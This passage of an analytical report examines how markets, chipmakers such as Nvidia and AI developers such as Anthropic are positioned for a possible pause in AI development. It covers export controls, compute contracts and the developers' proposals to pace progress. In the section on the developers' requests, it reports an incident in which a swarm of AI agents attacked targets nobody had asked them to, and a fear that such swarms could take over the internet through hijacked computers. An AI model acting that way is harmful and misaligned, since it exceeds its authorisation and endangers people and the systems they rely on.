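Investors and analysts offered two explanations for the cloud companies' gains on 4 November. According to Deutscher, the brokerages Needham and B. Riley Wealth and the technology analyst Ben Thompson said restrictions on new sites would make existing data centers more valuable by limiting supply. Robert Pavlik, a portfolio manager at Dakota Wealth Management, thought investors expected a slowdown to improve the companies' finances. Amazon, Meta and Google had recently been spending more cash than they brought in. A week before the election, Alphabet's shares fell 10% in after-hours trading when its cash flow was about $6.4 billion worse than analysts had forecast, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

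Scarcity explains the order of the gains somewhat better than cash savings do. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing capacity on a large scale, rose most. Meta's purchase commitments are mostly for capacity it rents from others, so scarcity would raise its costs, and its shares did slightly worse than the market. If investors had mainly valued the cash savings, Meta should have gained much more, since it had announced in October that it would sell up to $95 billion of new shares to pay for data centers. But these are only four companies on one day, and each has other businesses that the election could have affected.

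CoreWeave is harder to reconcile with either explanation. It had the worst day of any company in the first table, even though it owns working data centers that a construction pause would make scarcer. Thompson argues that sites for which a neocloud already has permission could become more valuable, while new ones would become harder to finance. A neocloud's share price depends heavily on sites it hasn't opened yet. CoreWeave is probably in a similar position to the expanding owner in the earlier example, who lost more at the delayed site than it gained at the finished one. Its debts also make waiting costly.

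A company is therefore likely to gain from a pause only if it owns a lot of finished capacity relative to what it still hopes to build and can survive the wait. Chipmakers have no finished data centers to offset lost orders. Micron's long-term customer contracts did little to reassure investors on 5 November.

If construction moved abroad, chipmakers such as Nvidia could recover some of the orders by selling the same chips to sites there, subject to export rules, but landlords with half-finished buildings in the United States couldn't move them. The day after the vote, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every large cloud company was considering sites elsewhere (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*).

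Utility shares fell only about 0.7% on 5 November, beating the market by 3.7 points, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s rough figures. Investors commonly buy utilities when they are nervous about other investments, so it is hard to tell how much data centers had to do with this. Companies that sell electricity at market prices are more vulnerable to changes in demand than ordinary utilities. Shares in Constellation Energy, one of the largest of these companies, fell more than 3.5% on 17 November, according to Morningstar's *Utilities Down on AI Demand Doubts* (2026), though investors that day were as worried about demand for AI as about politics.

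One power producer, Vistra, had already come out in favour of a pause. DiGangi (2026), in *Vistra supports Texas data center pause, execs say*, reported in August that Vistra's chief executive, Jim Burke, wanted the queues for grid connections "culled". After the election, Burke said that developers' speculation had inflated those queues across the country, especially in Texas (Howland (2026), *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). A company that already owns power plants may lose little when speculative projects drop out, and removing those projects could speed up connections for customers who intend to build.

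### Overinvestment or regulation

Several commentators and President Trump blamed the election for the crash. Oreskovic writes that investors panicked that the results would end the AI boom early or at least slow it a great deal. Simeon Wallis, chief investment officer at Aprio Wealth Management, told him that uncertainty about expansion in Texas, Georgia and Ohio was hitting chipmakers especially hard. Trump wrote that the market had crashed "because the Dumocrats had a big Tuesday".

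MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, call this a rewriting of history. They think shares crashed more because investors recognized that companies had built too much. On 14 October, three weeks before the vote, the research firm Gartner estimated that over $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030. A company must record an impairment, or write-down, when it no longer expects an asset to earn back the value in its accounts. According to MacCarthy and Klaus, Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and take in only $3.6 trillion of related revenue. CoreWeave's shares fell 17% in mid-October, and shares in other neoclouds also fell.

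The gap between those two sums isn't a forecast of losses, because a server bought in 2029 should earn revenue until about 2035, and the building around it for much longer. A fast-growing industry would show a large gap in 2030 even if every site eventually paid for itself. But the revenue also has to cover electricity and staff, so the industry's position is worse than the comparison suggests.

Other evidence puts the start of the decline before the election. *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms* (Mawson, 2026) quotes State Street Investment Management as saying that semiconductor shares worldwide were already 20% below their peak. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index was nearly 7% below its October record even after the rally of 4 November. State Street concluded that the election was "not the sole cause" of the correction but had accelerated it.

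The timing of the crash is hard to explain by regulation alone. Investors knew the main results before trading opened on 4 November, and the S&P 500 rose that day. If they had understood at once what the results meant for data centers, most of the fall should have come then. Powell McCormick's remarks may have made the consequences clearer to them, but AP also reports that most American shares were rising on the morning of 5 November before they lost their gains, which doesn't look like a considered response to an election two days earlier.

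The size of the falls also suggests that investors either expected construction pauses to spread well beyond the places that voted for them or were selling for other reasons as well. Micron and AMD fell by more than 17% in one day. By comparison, suppose a chipmaker gets 60% of its revenue from American data centers, and pauses stop 15% of the new capacity it had hoped to supply. It would lose 9% of its revenue. Even if that loss were permanent, it would justify a fall of about 9% in the share price, or somewhat more because some costs are fixed.

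A general loss of faith in AI spending because of overinvestment does not readily explain why investors chose 4 November to buy Amazon and Microsoft and sell CoreWeave and Nvidia, but the election does. The two explanations also depend on each other, because a construction pause helps the large cloud companies most if they have been building too much. MacCarthy and Klaus describe AI developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each spends enormous sums because its rivals do and all end up worse off. They quote the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who says the political backlash "might save them from themselves". A law that restrained every company at once would affect profits much as an agreement among them to build less would.

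If Gartner's estimate is roughly right, much of the capital in AI data centers will earn less than its owners expected, whether or not governments intervene. Owners lobbying against a construction pause would therefore have less to lose from one than the size of their investment implies. Some might even be privately relieved by a pause, but their suppliers would not be.

Interest rates explain little of the two-day movement. The yield on 10-year US government bonds, which sets a floor for what companies pay to borrow, fell from about 4.95% on election day to 4.89% on 4 November and 4.84% on 5 November. Falling yields normally help companies that depend on borrowing. But rates had risen for much of the year, and AP reports that AI shares had swung for months because investors worried that expensive borrowing would slow construction. A neocloud also pays well above the government's rate, and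 that gap can widen while government yields fall.

Company news distorts some individual figures. AMD had just reported much better profits than analysts expected, which is probably why it rose 1.0% on 4 November when a fund that tracks chipmakers fell 2.8%. The difference of 3.8 percentage points is a crude estimate of how much the good results raised AMD's share price. Without them, it might have fallen about as far as Nvidia's did. Qualcomm, which sells mostly phone chips, fell 9.5% on 5 November after giving a weak forecast, so its fall is poor evidence about data centers.

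### How much construction investors thought was at risk

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the American data center capacity due to open in 2028, according to a Reuters report that Mawson cites. Keith Parker, a UBS strategist, told Kiplinger that he expected most of the near-term effect to come from state regulation. A governor might stop issuing permits even if Congress only held hearings. This helps to explain why investors reacted even though Reuters (2026) had reported, before trading opened on 4 November, that analysts doubted any legislation could meaningfully stall construction.

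Other estimates range widely because they count different things. Wilden (2026) reported in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* that the energy analytics firm Orennia put 191 gigawatts of planned capacity at new risk, with the largest exposure in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. MacCarthy and Klaus cite a calculation that 41% of planned capacity is in states that back a pause. Ives expected at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centers to disappear, and up to 20% to face a much longer regulatory process.

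UBS's figure is probably the most useful for judging lost orders, since capacity due to open in 2028 is more likely to be built than the total developers have proposed. If Burke is right about speculation in the queues, much of Orennia's 191 gigawatts would never have been built anyway. Projects at risk can also move to another state or open late instead of being cancelled, and Ives still expected the industry to spend over $1 trillion in 2027.

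Investors disagreed about what candidates had promised. Wells Fargo estimates that Texas has 27% of planned US data center capacity, and Mollman reports that its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on an immediate moratorium on new approvals. A week after the election, Morningstar's *Utilities Down as Treasury Yields Rise* (2026) quoted J.D. Joyce, a Houston financial adviser who believed that she had said nothing about a moratorium and that other states would gladly take the projects anyway.

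### Why these prices cannot measure a training pause

The ballot measures and Hinojosa's proposal concerned where companies may build. Unlike limits on construction, a training pause would lower rents for computing capacity, as in the earlier hypothetical example, so Amazon's rise on 4 November is not evidence that its shareholders would welcome limits on training. If investors had thought the vote was more likely to lead to limits on training than on construction, Amazon's and Microsoft's share prices should have fallen.

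Anthropic, one of the companies with the most direct interest in training, had not yet listed its shares. Thompson suggested that limits on training the most advanced models might help Anthropic and OpenAI become profitable, because they could spend less on hardware. A share price for Anthropic would have helped show whether investors agreed.

The calls for a slowdown that AI company leaders made in September 2026 come closer to a test, since they concerned the pace of AI development itself. AI shares were at or near record prices soon afterwards. The Nasdaq reached its all-time high on 6 October, and Stanciuc dates Nvidia's record valuation of about $5.7 trillion to around the start of that month. The calls therefore did no lasting damage to prices. Investors may have thought a binding limit on training so unlikely that even the prospect of a ruinous one barely moved the shares. Shares could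 also have fallen for a day or two in September and recovered by October, which only prices from the days of the calls would show.

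## Nvidia, other chipmakers and the US export controls

No government has yet ordered an AI pause, but the United States has several times stopped Nvidia from selling AI chips to China. It used export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods abroad. Nvidia's response is the best available evidence of how a chipmaker behaves when a government blocks its sales, although Nvidia could still sell to American customers.

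### A chip with one market

In October 2023 the US government tightened its limits on the performance of chips sold to China, and Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to stay within them. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that selling the H20 to China would also require a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had agreed to buy, according to Game Industry Library's summary of a later quarterly report. AMD warned of charges of up to $800 million on its own chip for China, the MI308.

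Nvidia's charge covered what it had spent or owed, but it stood to gain more than that from reversing the rule. In May 2025 it told investors that the rule had kept it from shipping $2.5 billion of H20s in the quarter just ended and would reduce sales by about $8 billion in the next. Nvidia had already paid for most of those chips or promised to, so giving up the sales saved it little. The quasi-rent at stake over the two quarters was therefore probably much closer to the $10.5 billion in lost sales than to the $4.5 billion charge.

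Nvidia lost more on the H20 because it had designed the chip for the Chinese market, and few customers elsewhere wanted a deliberately slowed chip. It did later sell about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the charge.

### The campaign in Washington

Nvidia's most important lobbyist was its chief executive, Jensen Huang, but his early efforts failed. NPR reported on 9 April 2025 that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 chip after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. The same day, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20. On 14 April Nvidia announced that it and its partners would produce up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States over four years, and the government told it that day that the licence requirement would last indefinitely.

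Huang's main argument was that the controls helped Nvidia's Chinese competitors. In Taipei that May, he called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years. He argued that if Chinese developers couldn't buy Nvidia chips, they would write their software for Huawei's, and China might then sell the whole system to other countries. He also stressed the lost revenue. He estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call.

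The argument about competition depends on whether China would have built its own chip industry without the controls. China was subsidising one well before they began, and its government kept steering companies away from Nvidia after the US eased the controls. But the controls probably made Chinese customers more willing to accept inferior local chips.

Nvidia's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $640,000 in 2024 to several million dollars in 2025, but both sums are tiny beside a $50 billion market. Spending is a poor measure of how hard Nvidia lobbied, because meetings between a chief executive and a president cost almost nothing and are mostly missing from lobbying reports.

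### Lobbying or trade diplomacy

Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July 2025. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the H20, and AMD soon announced the same for the MI308. In August both companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from sales under these licenses. Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down.

Trade talks could explain the reversal equally well. China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and electronics, in April, and in June the US and China agreed to ease their restrictions on each other. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 licences were part of the deal over magnets.

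AMD received the same relief after a much less visible campaign, which seems to favour the diplomatic explanation. But AMD may have been free riding, in Olson's sense, on Nvidia's lobbying, since Nvidia had far more to gain. There are also more specific signs of Huang's influence. He bargained over the percentage himself, and Lutnick defended the sales by saying that Chinese developers should become addicted to American technology, which is close to Huang's argument. Diplomacy probably explains why the government wanted something to trade that summer, and lobbying may explain why it was willing to trade chips.

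Nvidia gained little from the victory. Chinese regulators questioned the company about the H20's security and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. According to VectorShift's summary, H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, which Nvidia blamed on geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a considerably stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue. Under terms the Commerce Department set in January 2026, officials would judge each application separately, an independent laboratory would test the chips, and Nvidia could send China at most half the volume it sold to American customers. Yet Nvidia's forecast in November 2026 still assumed no revenue from selling data center chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Even if lobbying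 in Washington removed the American obstacle to these sales, it could not remove China's.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act is a clearer test of lobbying because it was not part of a bargain with China. The bill, introduced by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025.

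Nvidia said the bill would solve a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers to serve others. Microsoft and Anthropic supported the bill in public, and Amazon reportedly did so in private. All three need large numbers of chips, and the bill would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. On 3 December 2025 Huang met Trump and then Republican senators, and that week negotiators left the measure out of the final defence bill.

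Nvidia thus won against some of its largest customers. This outcome fits the theory of lobbying by losers, since Amazon stood to gain only an earlier place in the queue, while Nvidia stood to lose a market it valued at $50 billion a year. But White House officials had also urged Congress to drop the bill, and Nvidia might well have lost without their help.

A year later Huang accepted much of the bill's aim. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, he listed the principle that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, but he didn't propose requiring this by law. He repeated that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but left out Nvidia's lost revenue. He mentioned jobs only briefly, though Nvidia had made an announcement about American manufacturing jobs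 earlier that week.

### What chip companies have at stake now

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centers. The company owns few factories and relies on other manufacturers, including TSMC and Foxconn of Taiwan. Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) lists both among the partners expanding capacity for Nvidia.

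A pause therefore can't strand many Nvidia plants, but it could leave Nvidia owing money for the output of other companies' plants. By secwatch.observer's count, Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. A year earlier they were $50.3 billion, according to Boardroom Alpha. At its latest profit margin, Nvidia spends about $29 billion a quarter on the goods it sells, so the commitments equal more than three years of production at the present rate, up from about ten months in October 2025. Nvidia expects to grow, which would use up the supplies sooner, but a pause could stop that growth.

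Some of this money helps suppliers expand production capacity. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, describes Nvidia's deals with six companies that make or test components. The extra supply is due in 2027 and 2028. Through these deals, Nvidia has in effect taken on part of its suppliers' risk of owning factories.

Nvidia has also taken on some of its customers' risk. Its total commitments to suppliers and customers have reached $540 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). In 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. If a halt left CoreWeave's data centers idle, Nvidia might lose sales to CoreWeave and, depending on how the contract treats a government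 order, also owe it money.

If a construction pause cut Nvidia's sales by a fifth for a year, the company would lose about $93 billion of revenue at the latest quarter's pace. If its suppliers let it cancel the matching orders, it would save $23 billion and be about $70 billion worse off. If they held it to every order, it would be $93 billion worse off, less the value of any parts it could use later. Nvidia would therefore have to negotiate with the government over the pause and with its suppliers over who pays for it.

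Companies that manufacture chips own plants that cost billions of dollars and last for many years. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, planned in January 2026 to spend $52-56 billion on plant and equipment that year. Micron's property, plant and equipment stood at about $47 billion in August 2025, before much of the present expansion. Both can switch some capacity to chips for phones and ordinary computers, which an AI pause wouldn't affect. But if every maker switched at once, prices would collapse. Micron went through a similar slump in its 2023 financial year, losing $5.8 billion when demand fell and it still had to pay for its factories.

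The two kinds of company would probably disagree about contracts. A memory maker with five-year agreements would want courts to enforce them during a pause, while Nvidia, as a buyer, would want the pause to release it from them. They would still be allies against the pause itself, and the manufacturers would add factories in particular American states, which Nvidia mostly lacks. TSMC, for example, has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona.

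### The November 2026 curbs

The US government tightened its export controls again on 19 November 2026. Banks began asking data center borrowers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to prove they held US export licences before drawing on loans to buy advanced chips. This put part of a $48 billion lending boom in Southeast Asia under scrutiny, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Bloomberg reported in a 25 November headline, reproduced in SnipVote's *Billions in Data Center Deals Grind to Halt After Chip Curbs* (2026), that billions of dollars of deals had stopped.

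Lenders can apply a chip restriction more widely than the government does, because they withhold money from projects that might later need a licence. Nvidia could therefore lose an order even where officials would have approved the sale.

Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that data centers in Asia responded by looking for American customers, and that rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chip fell. A shortage of new chips should have raised rents, so the fall suggests that the curbs also drove away tenants, probably Chinese developers who had been renting American chips over the internet. An owner of finished data centers can gain from a ban on new capacity only if its customers are allowed to keep renting.

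Nvidia had an interim chief executive when the curbs took effect. The company announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned, following reports that he had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort, and reinstated him on 23 November after hearing from senior US officials. Trump had publicly called for his return the day before (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Huang told senators that Trump also phoned him twice during his absence and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

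The curbs probably show that access has limits, since the administration was friendly enough to help Huang get his job back but still restricted his company's sales that same month. Huang's absence is a less likely explanation, because officials usually take months to draft such rules.

Nvidia has lost much of its goodwill in Congress. At the hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, promised to fight for limits on AI development in general (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, in case he declines to testify. Huang responded with concessions, describing a new board committee on export controls, a new chief compliance officer, and a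 technology called Fleet Intelligence that helps to detect smuggled chips.

### How chipmakers would act under a pause

Nvidia's record suggests it would first seek licences and exemptions from the president, then redesign its chips to fit whatever limit remained, and offer to help with enforcement.

| Measure | What Nvidia would lose | What it would probably seek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction pause | Orders for new American sites, though existing sites would still replace old chips | An exemption for unfinished sites, and easier export licences |
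| Training pause | Orders for the largest clusters, and some inference orders | A clear right to sell chips for inference |
| Limit on chip sales or production | All sales above the limit | Licences for named customers, perhaps in return for a share of revenue |
| Full halt | Nearly all data center revenue | An early end date, compensation and release from supply contracts |

If training were paused, customers who moved their training chips to inference would put off buying more, so Nvidia would lose some inference orders too. Nvidia might respond by designing chips that are good at inference but hard to link into large training clusters, much as it designed the H20 to fit an earlier export limit. It could also offer to build the equipment used to monitor the pause, which would be profitable and make Nvidia hard to exclude from decisions about the rules.

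A pause on US data center construction would make Nvidia much more dependent on foreign buyers, giving it reason to lobby harder against the curbs on chip exports to Southeast Asia. A government that wanted to slow AI worldwide would then have to defend the pause and the export curbs at the same time.

Export controls differ from a pause mainly because they left American demand intact. China accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the H20 rule, and growth elsewhere soon covered the loss. Nvidia still sent its chief executive to the White House repeatedly, so it would presumably fight a full halt much harder. The H20 charge is also a poor guide to what Nvidia would lose in a pause. Writing off 10% of its current supply commitments would cost $39 billion, more than half of its $65.3 billion net income for the latest quarter.

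Nvidia would also have different allies in a fight over an AI pause. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic could support the GAIN AI Act because fewer exports meant more chips for them. A training pause or a full halt would threaten their business, so they might join Nvidia in opposing it. A construction pause could divide them from Nvidia again, because the largest cloud companies are the customers most likely to profit from scarcity. Those companies account for 56% of Nvidia's data center revenue, according to secwatch.observer.

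The president can grant an export licence through his own officials, and he could veto a construction pause passed by Congress, but he can't simply cancel a state's refusal to issue building permits. To fight such a refusal, Nvidia would need to lobby governors and state legislatures, and a friendship with Trump might not help with them.

A pause only in the United States would strengthen Huang's argument about competition, since Chinese developers could keep working. If China joined the pause, he would have to argue that it would cheat. Huang told the Senate committee that he believes computers containing Nvidia's chips are being smuggled into China. That admission hurts Nvidia in the debate over export controls, but the company could cite such smuggling as evidence that no government can enforce a worldwide pause.

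## Cloud companies, AI developers and the calls to slow down

Nvidia fought the limits on its sales, but several AI developers have asked the government for limits on their own industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors on 2 November 2026 that it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and in November he proposed laws to make it do so. If capital at risk makes companies fight restrictions, Anthropic would be expected to oppose such laws strongly.

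The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Amodei opposes a pause and the limits he asked for would let Anthropic keep earning money from most of the chips it rents.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity. Suppliers want assured income before they build for one customer, so they use take-or-pay terms, under which the customer pays for an agreed minimum even if it uses less. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimums Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A Reuters report on an earlier draft of the filing, published by KSL as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), covers two more suppliers, the chip designer Broadcom and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

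| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches, or for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered |
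| Broadcom (September draft) | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | not given | Only after a default |
| xAI (September draft) | up to $84.5 billion | to 2029 | Mostly on 90 days' notice |

About $69.8 billion of the total falls due in the year from 30 September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Almost all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes another $150-175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed value.

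Agreements covering $213.8 billion of the commitments, or 24% of the total, either give a party the right to leave or depend on conditions that have not yet been met, such as a supplier's financing or regulatory approvals. But these agreements account for only $4.3 billion, or about 6%, of the money due in the first year. Anthropic would therefore have the least room to cancel if a pause began soon.

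Anthropic could survive a short halt. It held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, by Sean's count, and could borrow a further $14.8 billion. Its stock-market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), although existing shareholders may have received some of that. These sums total about $228 billion. If Anthropic had no revenue and paid for nothing else, it could meet its commitments for at least two years but probably not three, because the payments average about $116 billion a year after the first year.

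A slowdown that applied only to Anthropic might hurt it more than a brief halt for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic has to keep making its payments. If it held back a better model for six months and OpenAI didn't, Anthropic could lose revenue and still owe Google the minimum payment.

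### When a government forbids the use of contracted chips

Take-or-pay terms put the risk of weak demand on the buyer, but other clauses may decide who pays if a government order interferes with the contract. A force majeure clause excuses a party when an outside event, such as a war, a flood or an official ban, prevents it from doing what it promised. Many of these clauses don't excuse payments, since an order to stop training wouldn't prevent the buyer from paying. The excuse usually lasts only as long as the event, and some contracts let either side leave if the event continues past a set number of months.

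A change-of-law clause sets in advance who pays if a new law makes the contract illegal or more expensive to carry out. It might let a supplier raise its price, or it might require the two sides to renegotiate.

If a contract has neither clause, American courts can excuse a party when a government order makes performance impracticable or destroys the purpose of the deal. They rarely excuse a tenant who can still make some use of the property. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a car dealer had leased a site mainly to sell new cars. The federal government then restricted new-car sales because of the war, and the dealer moved out. The California Supreme Court held that he still owed the rent, partly because the site had other uses and partly because he could have foreseen the restrictions when he signed.

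By that reasoning, a developer would probably still owe its minimum payments during a training pause, because it could use the chips for inference. The court's point about foresight applies especially to Anthropic, whose chief executive has publicly asked for limits on AI development. The company would struggle to argue that it did not foresee a limit, at least under contracts it signed or amended after September 2026.

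Under a full halt, whether Anthropic still had to pay its cloud suppliers could depend on whom the order addressed. Google sells Anthropic the use of working computers. If the order forbade Google to run them, Google couldn't supply what it had promised, and a court might release Anthropic from paying. If the order only forbade Anthropic to use them, Google could say it was still ready to supply them and demand the minimum payment. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments to its three cloud suppliers average about $34 billion a year, so both sides would have reason to lobby over the wording even if both opposed the halt.

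Chip leases probably leave Anthropic more exposed. The owner of leased equipment has done most of its part once it delivers the equipment, and leases of this kind commonly require payment whatever happens afterwards. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a company set up to borrow roughly $35 billion, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees up to $29 billion of the debt. If a long halt led Anthropic to stop paying, Broadcom could owe up to that amount, and the lenders would have to recover any remaining debt from chips that nobody could lawfully run.

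Broadcom provides such a guarantee because lenders doubt Anthropic's long-term prospects. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that lenders have little evidence of how the company would fare through changes in technology, competition or regulation, and would ordinarily charge more for that uncertainty. The guarantee shifts much of the regulatory risk to Broadcom, a chip designer that would already lose orders in a halt and now has a second reason to oppose one.

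Under a construction pause, Anthropic would struggle to replace the computing capacity it had expected to receive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million partly to $5.0 billion of capacity under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its longer contracts. A ban on new data centers would raise short-term prices further, so Anthropic would pay more because of the same scarcity that may have lifted Amazon's shares after the election.

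### OpenAI's promises and the government backstop

OpenAI's commitments are harder to determine. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when he expected revenue to reach a yearly rate of just over $20 billion. The largest contracts known at the time were with Oracle, for about $300 billion, and Microsoft, for about $250 billion. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. That target covers a shorter period, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the earlier sum was planned spending that OpenAI was not yet obliged to make.

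Altman gave the $1.4 trillion figure while trying to end an argument about government support. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped for help from banks, private investors and perhaps the government, which could provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would make it cheaper to borrow for chips. Within hours she withdrew the remark, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States.

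The retraction did not cover OpenAI's request, made in late October 2025, that the White House widen a tax credit for chip manufacturing to include AI data centers. Altman also continued to defend public support for American industry in general.

Friar was asking for protection from losses, whatever their cause, not for freedom from rules. But a guarantee could also have made a pause less likely. If the government had guaranteed $100 billion of data center loans and a halt caused a third of them to fail with nothing recovered, the Treasury would owe the lenders about $33 billion. Officials would therefore have a new reason not to order a halt, even though the guaranteed lenders would have little reason to fight one. A data center owner might find this deterrent more reliable than years of lobbying, and nobody would have to argue publicly against safety rules.

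### What the developers asked for

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. They did not ask for a slowdown to begin.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

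Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states, especially China. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

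The second step needs government help because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to do. An agreement among competitors to release better products more slowly would normally look like a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging".

In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced systems. The government could block risky training. A developer that had made a much stronger model would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits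 are great, and he thinks developers can build AI safely.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on 30 November, under which companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

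| Proposal | What it would restrict | Nearest kind of pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing yet | None, though the tools could later support a training pause |
| Amodei, September | The rate of progress, by agreement | A partial training pause, with training allowed to continue |
| Amodei, November | Risky training, and early use of a much stronger model to build the next | A short training pause that depends on risk |
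| Altman and Brockman, November | Models above an agreed level of ability | A training pause that ends once the developer shows safeguards |

None of the four would ban data centers or switch off models that customers already use. Every developer could keep selling inference, and the cloud companies could keep building data centers.

The waiting period in Amodei's outline is also short, at 60 to 90 days. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. The waits would add up to one year only after four to six generations of much stronger models, unless other parts of the law also slowed development. Anthropic's commitments cost it about $17 billion every 90 days at the rate due in the first year, but it would lose only a fraction of that during a wait because it could use the idle chips for customers' work.

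OpenAI's version could restrict developers for longer, since any that failed to show adequate safeguards would have to stay at the limit. A limit on ability would not have to be constantly lowered as algorithms improve, unlike Barnett's limit on computation, but it needs a reliable measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He expected it to push developers towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If he is right, a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still sell a more capable model each year.

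### The leaked bill

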